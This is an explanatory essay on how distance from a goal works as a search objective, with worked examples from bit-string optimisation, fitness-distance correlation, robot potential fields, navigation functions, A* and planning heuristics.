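# Using distance from a goal as an objective function: when it guides a search and when it misdirects it

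## Matching a known string: how distance guides a search

A search problem consists of a set of candidates and a way to recognise the right one. Route planners look for a road to an address, chess programs for a good move, and engineers for a design that meets a specification. There are usually far more candidates than anyone can try, so a searcher needs a way to judge each attempt well before the search ends. One natural measure is distance from the goal. The searcher makes a small change, measures the distance again, keeps the change if the distance has shrunk, and repeats.

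Programmers and roboticists have used distance from a goal to guide searches for decades. In some tasks the distance leads directly to the goal, but in others it leads to a dead end, even though it is correct at the goal itself (zero there and nowhere else). A different failure occurs when people optimise a *proxy*, a quantity that is easier to measure than the thing they want, and the proxy is wrong at the goal, so the best-scoring candidate is not a good one. Searching for a hidden string of bits avoids this second failure because nobody can dispute what the goal is, and the example is small enough to work through with exact numbers.

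### Twenty bits, changed one at a time

Suppose someone writes down a target string of 20 zeros and ones, and a program has to find it without seeing it. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the program could visit, together with the moves that lead from one to another. Here it contains 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings, and each move flips one bit, so every string has 20 neighbours. The program submits a string and receives a score, which the search tries to raise or lower. The rule that produces the score is the *objective function*.

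The *measured distance* is the number a searcher uses for how far a state is from the goal. For bit strings, this is usually the Hamming distance, the count of positions at which two strings differ. The *remaining distance* is the length of the shortest available route from a state to the goal. When each move flips one bit, the Hamming distance equals the remaining distance. For example, a string with seven wrong bits is at Hamming distance seven, and flipping those bits in any order reaches the target in seven moves.

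The agreement depends on which moves the program can make. Suppose it could only flip two adjacent bits together. Each move would then change the number of wrong bits by two or leave it unchanged, so a string with one wrong bit could never reach the target, even though its measured distance would be only 1.

*Greedy search* always takes the move that most improves the score, without looking further ahead or recording where it has been. Whether it reaches the goal depends almost entirely on how the score is defined, as three scores for the same 20 bits show.

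### Counting the correct bits

The score is the number of correct bits. Greedy search needs 20 moves to correct a string with all 20 bits wrong, and it scores all 20 neighbours before each move, for a total of 400 evaluations. Randomized local search needs fewer evaluations on average. In the form given in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018), it flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the new string if its score is at least as high as the old one's.

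The expected number of flips is easy to work out. When k bits are wrong, a random flip hits one of them with probability k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k flips on average. Adding up the waits from k = 20 down to k = 1 gives

20 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 20 × 3.598 ≈ 72.

The sum in brackets is the 20th harmonic number. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) treats the process as a coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets that each contain a random coupon until they have the full set. For a set of n coupons, the expected number of purchases is n times the nth harmonic number, or roughly n ln n. The search slows toward the end, as coupon collecting does. On average, the first ten corrections take about 13 flips in total, while the last one alone takes 20.

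A random start gets about half the bits right, but it saves less than half the steps, because the search would have corrected those bits quickly anyway. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, put the expected number of steps at n times the (n/2)th harmonic number, minus one half, which is about 58 for 20 bits. Their result covers every monotonic function on bit strings, meaning every function whose score rises whenever a wrong bit becomes right. If one bit were worth a thousand points and the others one point each, the search would take just as long, because randomized local search accepts any new string that scores at least as high as the old one, regardless of the size of the improvement.

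The popular example of this kind of search is Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The target was a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space available, there are about 10^40 strings of that length, far too many for random typing to find the line. Dawkins's program copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated the process from that copy. It reached the target within a few dozen generations. Dawkins wanted to show how much faster selection works when it accumulates small gains, but he warned that the program is misleading as a picture of evolution, because evolution has no distant target. The warning also applies to engineering, because the program could measure closeness to the line only after Dawkins had typed it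 in.

### A needle and a trap

Now let the score be 1 for the target and 0 for every other string. Researchers call this a needle in a haystack. Login pages are deliberately designed this way, so a password with one wrong character gets the same refusal as a password with none right. Nearly the whole space is a *plateau*, a region where neighbouring states score the same, so the score gives no direction. A string with two wrong bits scores the same as a string with twenty. A program that lists the million or so possible strings without repetition will go through half of them on average. Randomized local search does worse because it accepts every equal-scoring flip and keeps returning to strings it has already tried.

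A third score is more harmful. It gives each string one point per *wrong* bit, except for the target, which scores 21. The target is still the best string in the space, but among all other strings the score rises with distance from the target. Greedy search from a random start adds errors one at a time until all 20 bits are wrong. It stops there with a score of 20, because any single flip would lower the score to 19. The all-wrong string is a *local optimum*, a state that scores better than all its neighbours but is not the goal.

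A search stuck at the all-wrong string could escape only by a larger jump. A common scheme in evolutionary computation flips each bit independently with probability 1/n, here 1/20, which changes one bit on average but sometimes several. Only one string scores higher than the all-wrong string, and reaching it takes all 20 flips at once. The probability of that is 20^-20, or about 10^-26. At a billion attempts a second, the expected wait is over three billion years, whereas blind guessing would need about a million attempts.

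This case, in which improving the score leads a search away from the goal, is called *deception*. The term goes back to David Goldberg's 1987 work on genetic algorithms, which keep a population of strings, let the better-scoring ones reproduce, and make offspring by crossover, which joins part of one parent to part of another. Crossover is meant to combine short pieces that do well on average into a whole that does well. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports that a problem was originally considered deceptive if the small pieces, once combined, did not lead to the global optimum.

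The 20-bit trap fully meets this definition. Strings whose first bit is right have a mean score of 9.5, against 10.5 for strings whose first bit is wrong. If the first ten bits are all right, the mean is about 5, and if they are all wrong, it is 15. Strings with the first 19 bits right average 11 (the target scores 21 and its neighbour 1), against 19.5 for strings with those bits all wrong. The correct piece averages less than the incorrect one at every size short of the complete string, so a genetic algorithm that assembles high-scoring pieces will assemble the all-wrong string.

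Lehman and Stanley use "deceptive" more loosely, for any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm does not reach the goal in a reasonable time. They chose this definition deliberately, to blame the objective function rather than the algorithm. It would probably also cover the needle-in-a-haystack problem, even though the objective there gives the search no direction. The narrower sense is more useful for telling failures apart, because it separates traps, which lead the search to the wrong place, from plateaus, where the search wastes effort.

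Lehman and Stanley's example of a Chinese finger trap is still a good illustration. The trap tightens when its victim pulls, and the way out is to push the fingers further in. Pushing in is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate state on a route to the goal, whether or not it resembles the goal. In the 20-bit trap, every route that flips one bit at a time reaches the target through one of the 20 strings with a single wrong bit, and those strings have the lowest score of all. Lehman and Stanley responded to such cases with novelty search, which drops the goal from the score.

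### When greedy search must succeed, and how long it may take

In a finite space, greedy search always reaches the goal if every non-goal state it can reach has a neighbour with a better score. Each move improves the score, so the search never visits a state twice and must eventually stop. It stops only at a state with no better-scoring neighbour, and under this condition that state must be the goal.

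The bit count satisfies the condition that every non-goal string has a better neighbour, because flipping any wrong bit raises the score. The needle breaks it nearly everywhere, since only the target's 20 neighbours have a better string next to them. The trap breaks it at only one of the 1,048,576 strings, but almost every climb ends there, so the search almost always fails. Difficulty therefore depends far more on how many climbs end at dead ends than on how many dead ends there are.

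The condition also doesn't limit how long the search takes. *Long path problems* (Horn, Goldberg and Deb, 1994) showed that a space can consist of a single hill, with every point on a simple path to the top, and still defeat a hill-climber. The climber improves steadily and is certain to reach the top eventually, but the path is too long to finish in a practical amount of time.

A long path can fit into a space where no two strings are more than n flips apart because the path folds. The construction starts with the one-bit path 0, 1 and adds two bits to each string in every round. The new path consists of the old path with 00 in front of every string, then the old path's last string with 01 in front, then the old path in reverse order with 11 in front of every string. The first round gives 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Each round slightly more than doubles the length of the path. Nine rounds give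 a path of 1,535 strings of 19 bits each, and strings of 199 bits have a path of about 2 × 10^30.

Suppose a string's score is its position along the path. Strings off the path score lower than any string on it, but their scores rise with the number of zeros they contain, which leads a climber back to the all-zeros string where the path begins. This scoring creates one hill with no dead ends. Starting from the all-zeros string of 19 bits, greedy search makes 1,534 moves, because the only better neighbour at each point is the next string on the path. Randomized local search would need about 29,000 flips.

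The goal is the string 11 followed by 17 zeros. It is two flips from the start, so the measured distance matches the fewest flips needed. Greedy search takes 1,534 steps because the first flip of the short route leaves the path and lowers the score. The score is not deceptive in the sense of leading to a dead end, but it leads to the goal by a much longer route. In early experiments by Horn and colleagues, a genetic algorithm with crossover alone outperformed hill-climbers on one such problem. The length of the search therefore depends on the available moves as well as the score, and a different set of moves can shorten it.

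### Fitness-distance correlation

In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* (1995), Jones and Forrest proposed a statistic for measuring in advance how well a score tracks the distance to the goal. The idea came from treating a genetic algorithm's score, its "fitness", like an estimate of distance in route search. In a related paper, *Genetic Algorithms and Heuristic Search*, they judged fitness functions by how closely the functions approximate an ideal estimate of that kind.

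To compute the statistic, take n strings, usually a random sample. Record the score f and the distance d to the nearest optimum for each, and calculate the ordinary correlation coefficient:

FDC = C / (σ_F × σ_D), where C = (1/n) Σ (f_i − f̄)(d_i − d̄).

C is the covariance of score and distance, f̄ and d̄ are their means, and σ_F and σ_D are their standard deviations. When higher scores are better, a helpful score rises as distance falls, so a good correlation is negative. Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues list Jones's three classes in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*: a problem is easy at −0.15 or below, difficult between −0.15 and +0.15, and misleading at +0.15 or above. Jones chose these thresholds from experience rather than deriving them, and he advised also checking a scatter plot of score against distance when the value is near zero.

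For the 20-bit scores one can compute the statistic over the entire space instead of a sample:

| Score | Value with d wrong bits | FDC | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit count | 20 − d | −1 | easy |
| Needle | 1 if d = 0, otherwise 0 | −0.004 | difficult |
| Trap | 21 if d = 0, otherwise d | +0.99996 | misleading |

All three verdicts are correct, though the needle's value is somewhat artificial. A sample of a few thousand strings would almost certainly miss the target, so every score in it would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero.

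Jones and Forrest reported that the measure also did well on harder cases. It rated as easy some problems that genetic algorithms solved without trouble even though they were deceptive in Goldberg's sense, and it rated as difficult some non-deceptive problems that genetic algorithms failed on. This is decent evidence that the relation between score and distance is more closely tied to difficulty than the formal definition of deception is.

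The weak point is the word "distance". Jones and Forrest used Hamming distance, which is the remaining cost for a search that flips single bits. Genetic algorithms also use crossover, and crossover can change half a string in one move. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built a counterexample on this gap. His target is the string of all ones, and his score depends on the number of switches between 0 and 1 along a string. A string with d wrong bits out of L has 2d(L − d)/L switches on average. Altenberg's score is 1 minus the ratio of a string's actual switches to that average, with a floor at zero, and the target scores 1. (He also lowered the score of the all-zeros string slightly, so that only one string is best.)

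Among 20-bit strings, ten zeros followed by ten ones has one switch, compared with an average of 10, and scores 0.9. A string with one wrong bit scores 0.47 if that bit is at an end and 0 if it is anywhere else. Over the whole space, the correlation between score and distance from the target is essentially zero, and Altenberg's scatter plot for 64-bit strings shows no pattern that could guide a search. By Jones's rules, the problem should be about as hard as random search.

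A genetic algorithm with single-point crossover and no mutation solved it fairly easily. The crossover cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the tails. If one parent is ten zeros and ten ones, and the other is ten ones and ten zeros, a cut in the middle yields the target. On 24-bit strings, all 200 of Altenberg's runs succeeded, after scoring 56,300 strings on average, about 0.3% of the possible strings. On 50-bit strings, only 41% of runs succeeded, but the successful runs scored roughly a billionth of the possible strings. When Altenberg replaced crossover with mutation, the search settled on the half-and-half strings and never found the target.

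The same score was therefore easy to optimize with one set of moves but trapped a search that used another, and its correlation with Hamming distance could not distinguish the two cases. When Altenberg measured distance in crossovers instead, the correlation became clearly negative and the prediction was correct. Jones had already called it alarming that his statistic ignored the moves, and had recommended distances based on them. The counterexample therefore counts more against Hamming distance than against the idea of correlating score with distance. It does not settle whether strongly positive or negative correlations can mislead as badly as those near zero. Galván-López and colleagues cite later work with examples constructed to make the statistic misleading, as well as many problems where researchers used it successfully.

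Altenberg also considered a predictor that doesn't use distance: the chance that a move improves on its starting point. It correctly flagged the half-and-half strings, from which no single mutation leads to the target. But it requires running the search to see which strings turn up, and it is misleading on long paths, where the chance of improvement stays high along a route too long to finish.

A more basic drawback of fitness-distance correlation is that calculating it requires the distance to the best solution, which must therefore already be known. It can help explain why a search worked on a test problem, but it is of little use for deciding whether to trust a score on a new one. Galván-López and colleagues credit Leonardo Vanneschi and his collaborators with the first substitute that works without a known optimum, the negative slope coefficient.

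### Eight queens and fresh starts

Many scores can be computed without a known solution, although the correlation requires one. The eight-queens puzzle asks for eight queens on a chessboard such that none attacks another. Suppose each column holds one queen, and a move slides a queen to another square in its column. There are 8^8 boards, about 17 million, and each has 56 neighbours. The score, which the search now tries to lower, is the number of pairs of queens that attack each other. Anyone can count these pairs on any board, and the count is zero exactly when the board is a solution.

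The number of attacking pairs does not measure how many moves remain, however. A board with one attacking pair can be several moves from any solution and have no better neighbour. According to the University of Washington's lecture slides *Local Search and Optimization*, steepest descent, which is greedy search on a score to be lowered, reaches a solution from only 14% of random starting boards and gets stuck at a local optimum from the other 86%. It is quick either way, averaging four moves when it succeeds and three when it gets stuck.

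Because a failed attempt takes little computation, the program can simply restart from a new random board. *Optimization Problems and Local Search*, a Colorado State University lecture, gives the arithmetic. If one attempt fails with probability 0.86, then k independent attempts all fail with probability 0.86^k, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 0.9999997. At a 14% success rate, finding a solution takes an average of about seven attempts and 22 moves in total, for which the program scores only about 1,600 of the 17 million possible boards.

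Restarts are far less effective on the 20-bit trap. Steepest ascent finds the target only if it starts there or one flip away, which is true of just 21 strings, so it needs about 50,000 restarts on average. Each restart scores about 220 strings, for a total of about 11 million, roughly ten times as many as scoring every possible string once.

Another remedy is to let each move change more of the candidate solution. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, exchanging three links of the tour at a time leads to better local optima than exchanging two, according to the Colorado State lecture. This leaves more neighbours to examine before each move. If a move could flip any number of the 20 bits, every string would be a neighbour of every other and no local optima would remain, but choosing one move would take about a million evaluations.

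Restarts can beat a trap if the region leading to the goal is wide enough. The University of Edinburgh's *Fitness Distance Correlation*, a tutorial sheet, shows a gentler trap in which the score climbs towards the target over the last stretch and towards the wrong end everywhere else. Suppose that in a 20-bit string the score is lowest at five wrong bits, rises by one point for each further error to reach 15 when every bit is wrong, and rises by four points for each correction to reach 20 at the target. The correlation between score and distance is still +0.97, well inside Jones's misleading class, and a single climb ends at the all-wrong string about 98 times in 100. But 21,700 strings, or one in 48, lie within five flips of the target. Steepest ascent with restarts should therefore find the target after about 48 attempts and 10,000 evaluations, one hundredth of the space.

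## Getting round a wall: the same distance with and without a map

A walker on a square grid starts at (0,0) and has to reach a goal at (6,0), moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time. A wall fills the five cells at x = 3 from y = −2 to y = 2, and the rest of the grid is open. The usual measured distance is the *Manhattan distance*, which adds the number of columns and the number of rows between a cell and the goal and ignores walls. From the start, the Manhattan distance is 6, but the remaining cost, the length of the shortest real route, is 12, because the walker has to climb three rows, cross six columns and come back down three rows (or take the mirror-image route below the wall).

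Greedy search steps to (1,0) and then to (2,0), where the measured distance is 4 and the remaining cost is 10. The wall blocks the next cell to the right. The other three neighbours are all at distance 5, so the search stops. A shortest way out runs up beside the wall and over the top:

| Cell | Measured distance | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | 6 | 12 |
| (2,0) | 4 | 10 |
| (2,1) | 5 | 9 |
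| (2,2) | 6 | 8 |
| (2,3) | 7 | 7 |
| (3,3) | 6 | 6 |
| (6,0), the goal | 0 | 0 |

For three moves the measured distance rises while the number of moves left falls. Both are 7 at (2,3), and they agree for the rest of the way. A greedy walker can still go wrong at (2,3), because two neighbouring cells, (3,3) and (2,2), tie at distance 6. The first is above the wall, but from the second the walk leads straight back down to (2,0).

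Like the 20-bit trap, this grid has only one local optimum, at (2,0), but every greedy walk that starts left of the wall, in the five rows it covers, ends there.

### Robots steered by attraction and repulsion

Roboticists met this trap when they began steering robots with *artificial potential fields*. The goal attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and it follows the sum of the forces. Khatib developed the method, mainly for robot arms, in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986). The attraction comes from a potential of ½kd², where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and k sets the strength. An obstacle at distance ρ adds ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² within a cut-off distance ρ₀ and nothing beyond it. The repulsion therefore grows without limit as the arm nears a surface.

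The method was attractive because it was fast. Earlier systems treated collision avoidance as a planning problem, and their planners ran several orders of magnitude slower than a robot could respond. A potential field needs only the goal's position and the distance to nearby obstacles. Khatib's controller for a PUMA 560 arm updated its commands 225 times a second, and the arm could avoid moving obstacles that a vision system tracked.

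Repulsion keeps the robot off a wall but does not lead it round one. In front of a flat wall, the repulsion pushes the robot straight back and the goal pulls it straight ahead, so the forces cancel a short way from the surface. If something nudges the robot sideways, the goal pulls it back towards the middle. Khatib himself wrote that in cluttered surroundings the field can have local minima where the robot comes to rest before reaching its goal, because the method uses only local information.

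He intended a higher-level planner to choose intermediate goals and the field only to bring the robot to each one in turn. On the grid, one intermediate goal at (3,3) is enough. From the start to (3,3), and from (3,3) to the goal, the Manhattan distance equals the remaining cost, and greedy search completes each half in six moves. But whoever sets this intermediate goal has to know where the wall ends. A greedy search on Manhattan distance would not choose (3,3), because it is as far from the goal as the start is.

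In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) listed four problems they had met while driving their robot, CARMEL. The first was that the robot could get trapped, typically in a dead end such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle. Rules of thumb could get it out, but by poor routes, so they had the steering program check for traps and call a global planner when it detected one.

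Their other three problems have little to do with distance from the goal. A robot may fail to pass through a doorway because the repulsive forces of the two door posts add up to a push away from the opening. It may also oscillate from side to side when it drives along an uneven wall. The oscillation is worse in a narrow corridor, where both walls repel the robot. In one run, a step in the corridor wall made CARMEL oscillate until it hit something. Their analysis shows that oscillation becomes more likely with higher speed, slower steering and longer delays between measurements, which explains why people who worked with simulations or slow robots had not noticed it. Koren and Borenstein then gave up potential fields altogether, but mostly because of the oscillations, so their decision is weaker evidence about local minima than the paper's reputation might suggest.

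A robot without a map can get round a wall if it stops being greedy for a while. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026) mentions the "Bug" family of algorithms, which follow an obstacle's boundary using only local sensing. A simple rule of this kind is to follow the wall until the goal is closer than it was when the robot first met the wall, then head for the goal again. On the grid, the walker meets the wall at distance 4, goes up and over it, and leaves it at (4,1), where the distance is 3. The trip takes 12 moves, the same as the shortest route. The walker has to remember only the distance at which it met the wall. But it has to guess which way to turn, and if the wall ended nearby at the top and a kilometre away at the bottom, a wrong guess would mean a long detour.

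### Fields with a single minimum

Other roboticists kept the potential field but changed its shape. A *navigation function* is a smooth potential with its only minimum at the goal and its highest value exactly at the edges of the obstacles. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) showed how to build such functions for a wide range of obstacle shapes. A robot that follows one reaches the goal from almost every starting position without hitting anything.

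The simplest case is a round room with round obstacles. *Conformal Navigation Transformations with Application to Robot Navigation in Complex Workspaces* (2022) gives a formula of the form

φ = γ / (γ^k + β)^(1/k).

Here γ measures how far the robot is from the goal, and β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. Each factor is zero at the edge of its obstacle or wall. So φ is 0 at the goal, where γ = 0, and 1 at the edge of any obstacle, where β = 0. In between there may be local minima, but they disappear once k exceeds a threshold that depends on the room. Rimon and Koditschek extended the construction to more complicated rooms by stretching the round one. They first turned discs into star-shaped obstacles, which have an inner point that can be joined to any other point in the shape by a straight line that stays inside. They then joined overlapping stars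 into larger obstacles.

The guarantee covers "almost" every start because a smooth field must have other flat points when the space has holes. Suppose an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal. A robot that starts a little to either side goes round that side. Between these starts is a line of starts from which the robot goes round neither side and instead comes to a *saddle point*, where the potential is lowest along the line but falls away on both sides. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, explains that the starts leading to such points must form a set of measure zero, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of reaching one. Rimon and Koditschek add that no smooth controller that stays fixed over time can do better.

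The grid example starts from one of the unlucky positions. The point (0,0) lies on the line of symmetry through the wall and the goal, so a navigation function that treats both sides alike would bring the robot to a halt at a saddle point in front of the wall. A nudge would then send it round the wall, whereas in Khatib's field the robot stops at a local minimum and would return there after a nudge.

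But building the function requires complete knowledge of the obstacles. According to the summary of *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992), the function encodes complete information about the free space and the goal. Two years earlier, Rimon and Koditschek had called the assumption of perfect information unrealistic and left relaxing it for later. Later work has relaxed it only partly. *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (2016) uses only obstacles near the robot, but it assumes that the robot knows an obstacle's exact shape as soon as it sees part of it. In *Correct-by-Construction Navigation Functions with Application to Sensor Based Robot Navigation* (2021), the robot adds obstacles to its model as it moves. A navigation function exists in principle for every obstacle course, but *Conformal Navigation Transformations*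 (2022) reported that nobody had an efficient general method for constructing one.

Fields based on the Laplace equation also have no false minima. On a grid, the equation makes each free cell's value the average of its neighbours' values, with the goal held low and the obstacles held high, so no free cell can be lower than all its neighbours. Pritamani (2026) points out in *Frontier Voltage Boost Laplacian Path Planning* that the older potential fields are easier to use because the robot can calculate them just at the points of interest. The Laplace equation has to be solved for the whole map because it links every cell to its neighbours.

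The simplest fix is to replace the measured distance with the number of moves left to the goal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a *wavefront planner*, which spreads values outward from the goal across a grid. The goal gets 0, its open neighbours get 1, their unnumbered neighbours get 2, and so on. In the example, (2,0) gets 10, (2,1) gets 9 and (2,3) gets 7. Every numbered cell except the goal now has a neighbour whose number is one lower, so the same greedy walker, which got stuck before, reaches the goal in 12 moves. But the planner has to number 242 cells before the wave reaches the start.

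### A*: adding up the cost so far

A route planner can do with far fewer cells if it uses the measured distance as a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining cost, and does not rely on it alone. The standard method is A* (pronounced "A star"). Veerapaneni, Saleem and Likhachev (2022), in *Learning Local Heuristics for Search-Based Navigation Planning*, describe it as a search that ranks each state by the sum

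f = g + h,

where g is the cost of getting there from the start and h is the heuristic. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet examined. It repeatedly takes the cell with the smallest sum off the list, examines it, and adds its open neighbours with their own sums. It stops when the cell it takes off the list is the goal.

On the grid it goes as follows, with Manhattan distance as h.

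1. The start has the sum 0 + 6 = 6. Its neighbour (1,0) has 1 + 5 = 6, and (2,0) has 2 + 4 = 6. A* examines these three cells first, just as greedy search did.
2. At (2,0) the wall blocks the way. The cells above and below go on the list at 3 + 5 = 8, and no cell with a sum of 6 is left. A* now works through the seven cells whose sum is 8. Some are next to the wall, while others, such as (0,1), are back near the start.
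3. Nine cells with a sum of 10 follow, including (2,2) at 4 + 6.
4. The first cells with a sum of 12 are now on the list, among them (2,3) at 5 + 7. From here each move along the route adds one to g and takes one off h, so the sum stays at 12 all the way to the goal. If A* breaks ties in favour of the smaller heuristic, it examines seven more cells and then takes the goal off the list.

That makes 26 cells for a route of 12 moves, compared with 242 for the wavefront. The Manhattan distance is off by a factor of 2.5 at (2,0), yet it saves nearly 90% of the work, mainly because it keeps the search from spreading behind the start.

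The route is guaranteed to be a shortest one because the Manhattan distance is *admissible*, meaning that it never exceeds the remaining cost. Suppose A* takes the goal off its list at a cost of C while some cheaper route exists. Follow the cheaper route from the start to the first cell that A* has not examined. That cell is on the list. Its cost so far plus its heuristic cannot exceed the cost of the whole cheaper route, since the heuristic does not overstate what remains. Its sum is therefore below C, and A* would have taken it before the goal. (The argument needs A* to have found the cheapest way to each cell by the time it examines it. This holds here because Manhattan distance changes by only one per move. With some other admissible heuristics, A* has to examine a cell again when it finds a cheaper way there.)

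A misleading distance thus slows A* but does not change the length of the route it returns. If the wall were 101 cells tall instead of five, the shortest route would be 108 moves, and A* would examine 2,858 cells, nearly all of them in the pocket behind the wall. The greedy walker would still stop at (2,0) after two moves.

A* can jump between distant cells because it is planning, which means working out the consequences of moves in a model before making the first one. The 26 cells it tries are entries in a computer's memory, so switching to one on the far side of the grid requires no travel. A robot that tried the cells in the same order on a real floor would have to walk back and forth between them.

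### Greedy best-first search

On this grid, keeping a list of alternatives is enough to get round the wall, even without the cost so far that A* uses. *Greedy best-first search* keeps the same kind of list but ranks cells by the heuristic alone. It too goes straight to (2,0). It then takes the next-best cells from the list, which are (2,1) and (2,−1) at distance 5, followed by the four cells at distance 6 and then those at distance 7. Once it examines (2,3) or its mirror image below the wall, it finds a cell at distance 6 beyond the wall and goes straight from there to the goal. It examines between 16 and 21 cells, depending on how it breaks ties, fewer than A* does.

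Wilt and Ruml (2014), in *Speedy versus Greedy Search*, compare the process to pouring water onto the starting point. The water runs downhill, fills the hollow, and spills over the lowest point of the rim. Each route from a state to the goal has a highest heuristic value, and they call the lowest of these maxima the state's *high-water mark*. On the grid, the start's high-water mark is 7, because every route round the wall passes through a cell at distance 7 or more. They prove that greedy best-first search always examines at least one state at the start's high-water mark and never one above it.

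The same theorem shows that greedy best-first search can return a longer route than necessary. Suppose the wall had a gap at (3,0) that opened into a closed, winding passage, and that the passage took 16 moves from (2,0) to the goal but always stayed within six cells of the goal. Greedy best-first search would follow the passage and return a route of 18 moves. It would never examine (2,3), which is seven cells from the goal, so it would miss the 12-move route over the top that A* would find.

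Many planners accept longer routes so that they can find one faster. Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a constant larger than one, which makes A* behave more like greedy best-first search as the constant grows.

### What makes a planning problem easy

How well a heuristic guides a search depends on how hard its hollows are to leave, which can be measured in more than one way. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, studied 30 standard test domains for planning programs, including all those from the first four international planning competitions. In one, trucks and aeroplanes deliver parcels; in others, a robot arm stacks blocks or a lift carries passengers. The programs describe each action by what it requires, what it makes true and what it makes false (its "delete list"). The heuristic that dominated the competitions counts the actions needed to reach the goal if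 nothing ever becomes false.

In Hoffmann's small example, a vehicle and one parcel are at the first of two locations, a second parcel is at the other, and the parcels have to swap locations. The real solution takes six actions: load, drive, unload, load, drive back, unload. Under the heuristic, no fact becomes false, so the vehicle is still at the first location after driving to the second. The drive back is therefore unnecessary, and the heuristic gives five actions.

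Hoffmann proved properties of the landscape under an ideal version of this heuristic, which always finds the shortest such simplified plan. Of the 30 domains, 24 have no unrecognised dead ends, which are states that cannot reach the goal but still get a finite estimate from the heuristic. (An example is a truck that has two trips to make and fuel for only one, because the heuristic lets it use the same fuel twice.) In 17 of those 24, a search can always leave a local minimum within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem, and 13 of the 17 have no local minima at all. In 12 of the 17, a search can also leave any flat region within a fixed number of steps.

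These 12 domains suit Hoffmann's own planner, FF, particularly well. When FF finds no better neighbour, it looks at all states two steps away, then three, and so on until it finds a better one. The effort grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a fixed limit on that number keeps the total manageable. The proof assumes the ideal heuristic, which is too hard to compute exactly, so FF uses an approximation. In Hoffmann's experiments, the approximation kept most of the favourable landscape in many domains. Planning researchers wrote these domains as test problems, though, so the proportions may not carry over to problems from elsewhere.

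Hoffmann measures the *exit distance*, which is the number of steps to the nearest state that has the same heuristic value and a better neighbour. On the grid with Manhattan distance, the exit distance from (2,0) is 6, the length of the path round the wall to (4,2). FF's method would search the 63 cells within six moves and find a better one at the seventh. The exit distance grows with the wall, reaching 102 steps if the wall is 101 cells tall, so grids with walls of arbitrary length lack, under Manhattan distance, the property that makes the 12 domains easy.

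Hoffmann also measured the size of local minima and found nothing of interest in it. Wilt and Ruml came to the opposite view. They ran greedy best-first search on four problems, in each case with several ways of pricing the moves, and recorded how large the local minima were and how many states the search examined:

| Problem | What the heuristic estimates | Expected size of a local minimum | States examined |
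|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tiles (3×4) | number of steps | 2.01 | 801 |
| | cost, tile n costing 1/n | 87.23 | 93,010 |
| | cost, tile n costing 1/(12 − n) | 1.94 | 855 |
| Robot navigation | number of steps | 8.48 | 156 |
| | cost, diagonal moves costing √2 | 7.27 | 153 |
| Towers of Hanoi (12 discs, 4 pegs) | number of steps | 1,892 | 36,023 |
| | cost, large discs dearest | 201 | 4,663 |
| | cost, small discs dearest | 4,416 | 559,250 |
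| TopSpin (ring of 12 discs) | number of steps | 250 | 933 |
| | cost, sum of disc numbers | 2.65 | 749 |
| | cost, each disc 1 or 10 | 2.64 | 441 |

Researchers had generally found that a search finishes sooner if it estimates the number of remaining steps and ignores their costs. In an extreme case, the tile puzzle with costs of 1/n, this reduced the number of states searched from 93,010 to 801. But counting steps did worse on the Towers of Hanoi when large discs cost the most to move, and on both versions of TopSpin with move costs. The size of the minima predicts the outcome better. Within each problem, smaller minima went with less work, except for two versions of the tile puzzle that were nearly equal in both minimum size and work.

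Wilt and Ruml also give a reason why counting steps usually helps. Suppose the largest weight of any move is 1, the smallest is ε, and the heuristic at one state is too low by about 1. If every move onward has weight ε, each move can reduce that error by at most ε. With two branches at every state, the search examines about 2^(1/ε) states before it leaves the region, which is about a million for ε = 0.05. If every step counts as 1, a single step can correct the error.

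The disagreement about size is partly about definitions. Hoffmann defines a local minimum as a connected region in which every state has the same value and from which no level path leads to a better state. On the grid, this is the single cell (2,0). Wilt and Ruml count every state from which all routes to the goal first go uphill. On the grid, these are the nine cells behind the wall at distance 6 or less, which are exactly the cells that greedy best-first search has to examine before it can leave. With a wall of 101 cells, there are 2,601 such cells, while Hoffmann's minimum is still one cell. Hoffmann's definition suits FF, which searches outward from where it is stuck, while Wilt and Ruml's suits greedy best-first search, which examines the whole region behind the wall that they count.

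Wilt and Ruml point out that even a heuristic that gave a thousand times the remaining cost would guide greedy best-first search perfectly, because only the order of the states matters. In A*, the same heuristic would outweigh the cost so far and would not be admissible.

### Where heuristics come from

Manhattan distance and the planners' heuristic both come from dropping one of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that is left, and using the length of that solution as the estimate. On a grid, dropping the rule that walls block movement gives the Manhattan distance. Also dropping the rule that moves follow rows and columns gives the straight-line distance. In a sliding-tile puzzle, as Wilt and Ruml note, Manhattan distance comes from allowing several tiles to occupy the same place.

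Estimates made this way are always admissible. Dropping a constraint can add routes but removes none, so the shortest route in the easier problem cannot be longer than the shortest real one.

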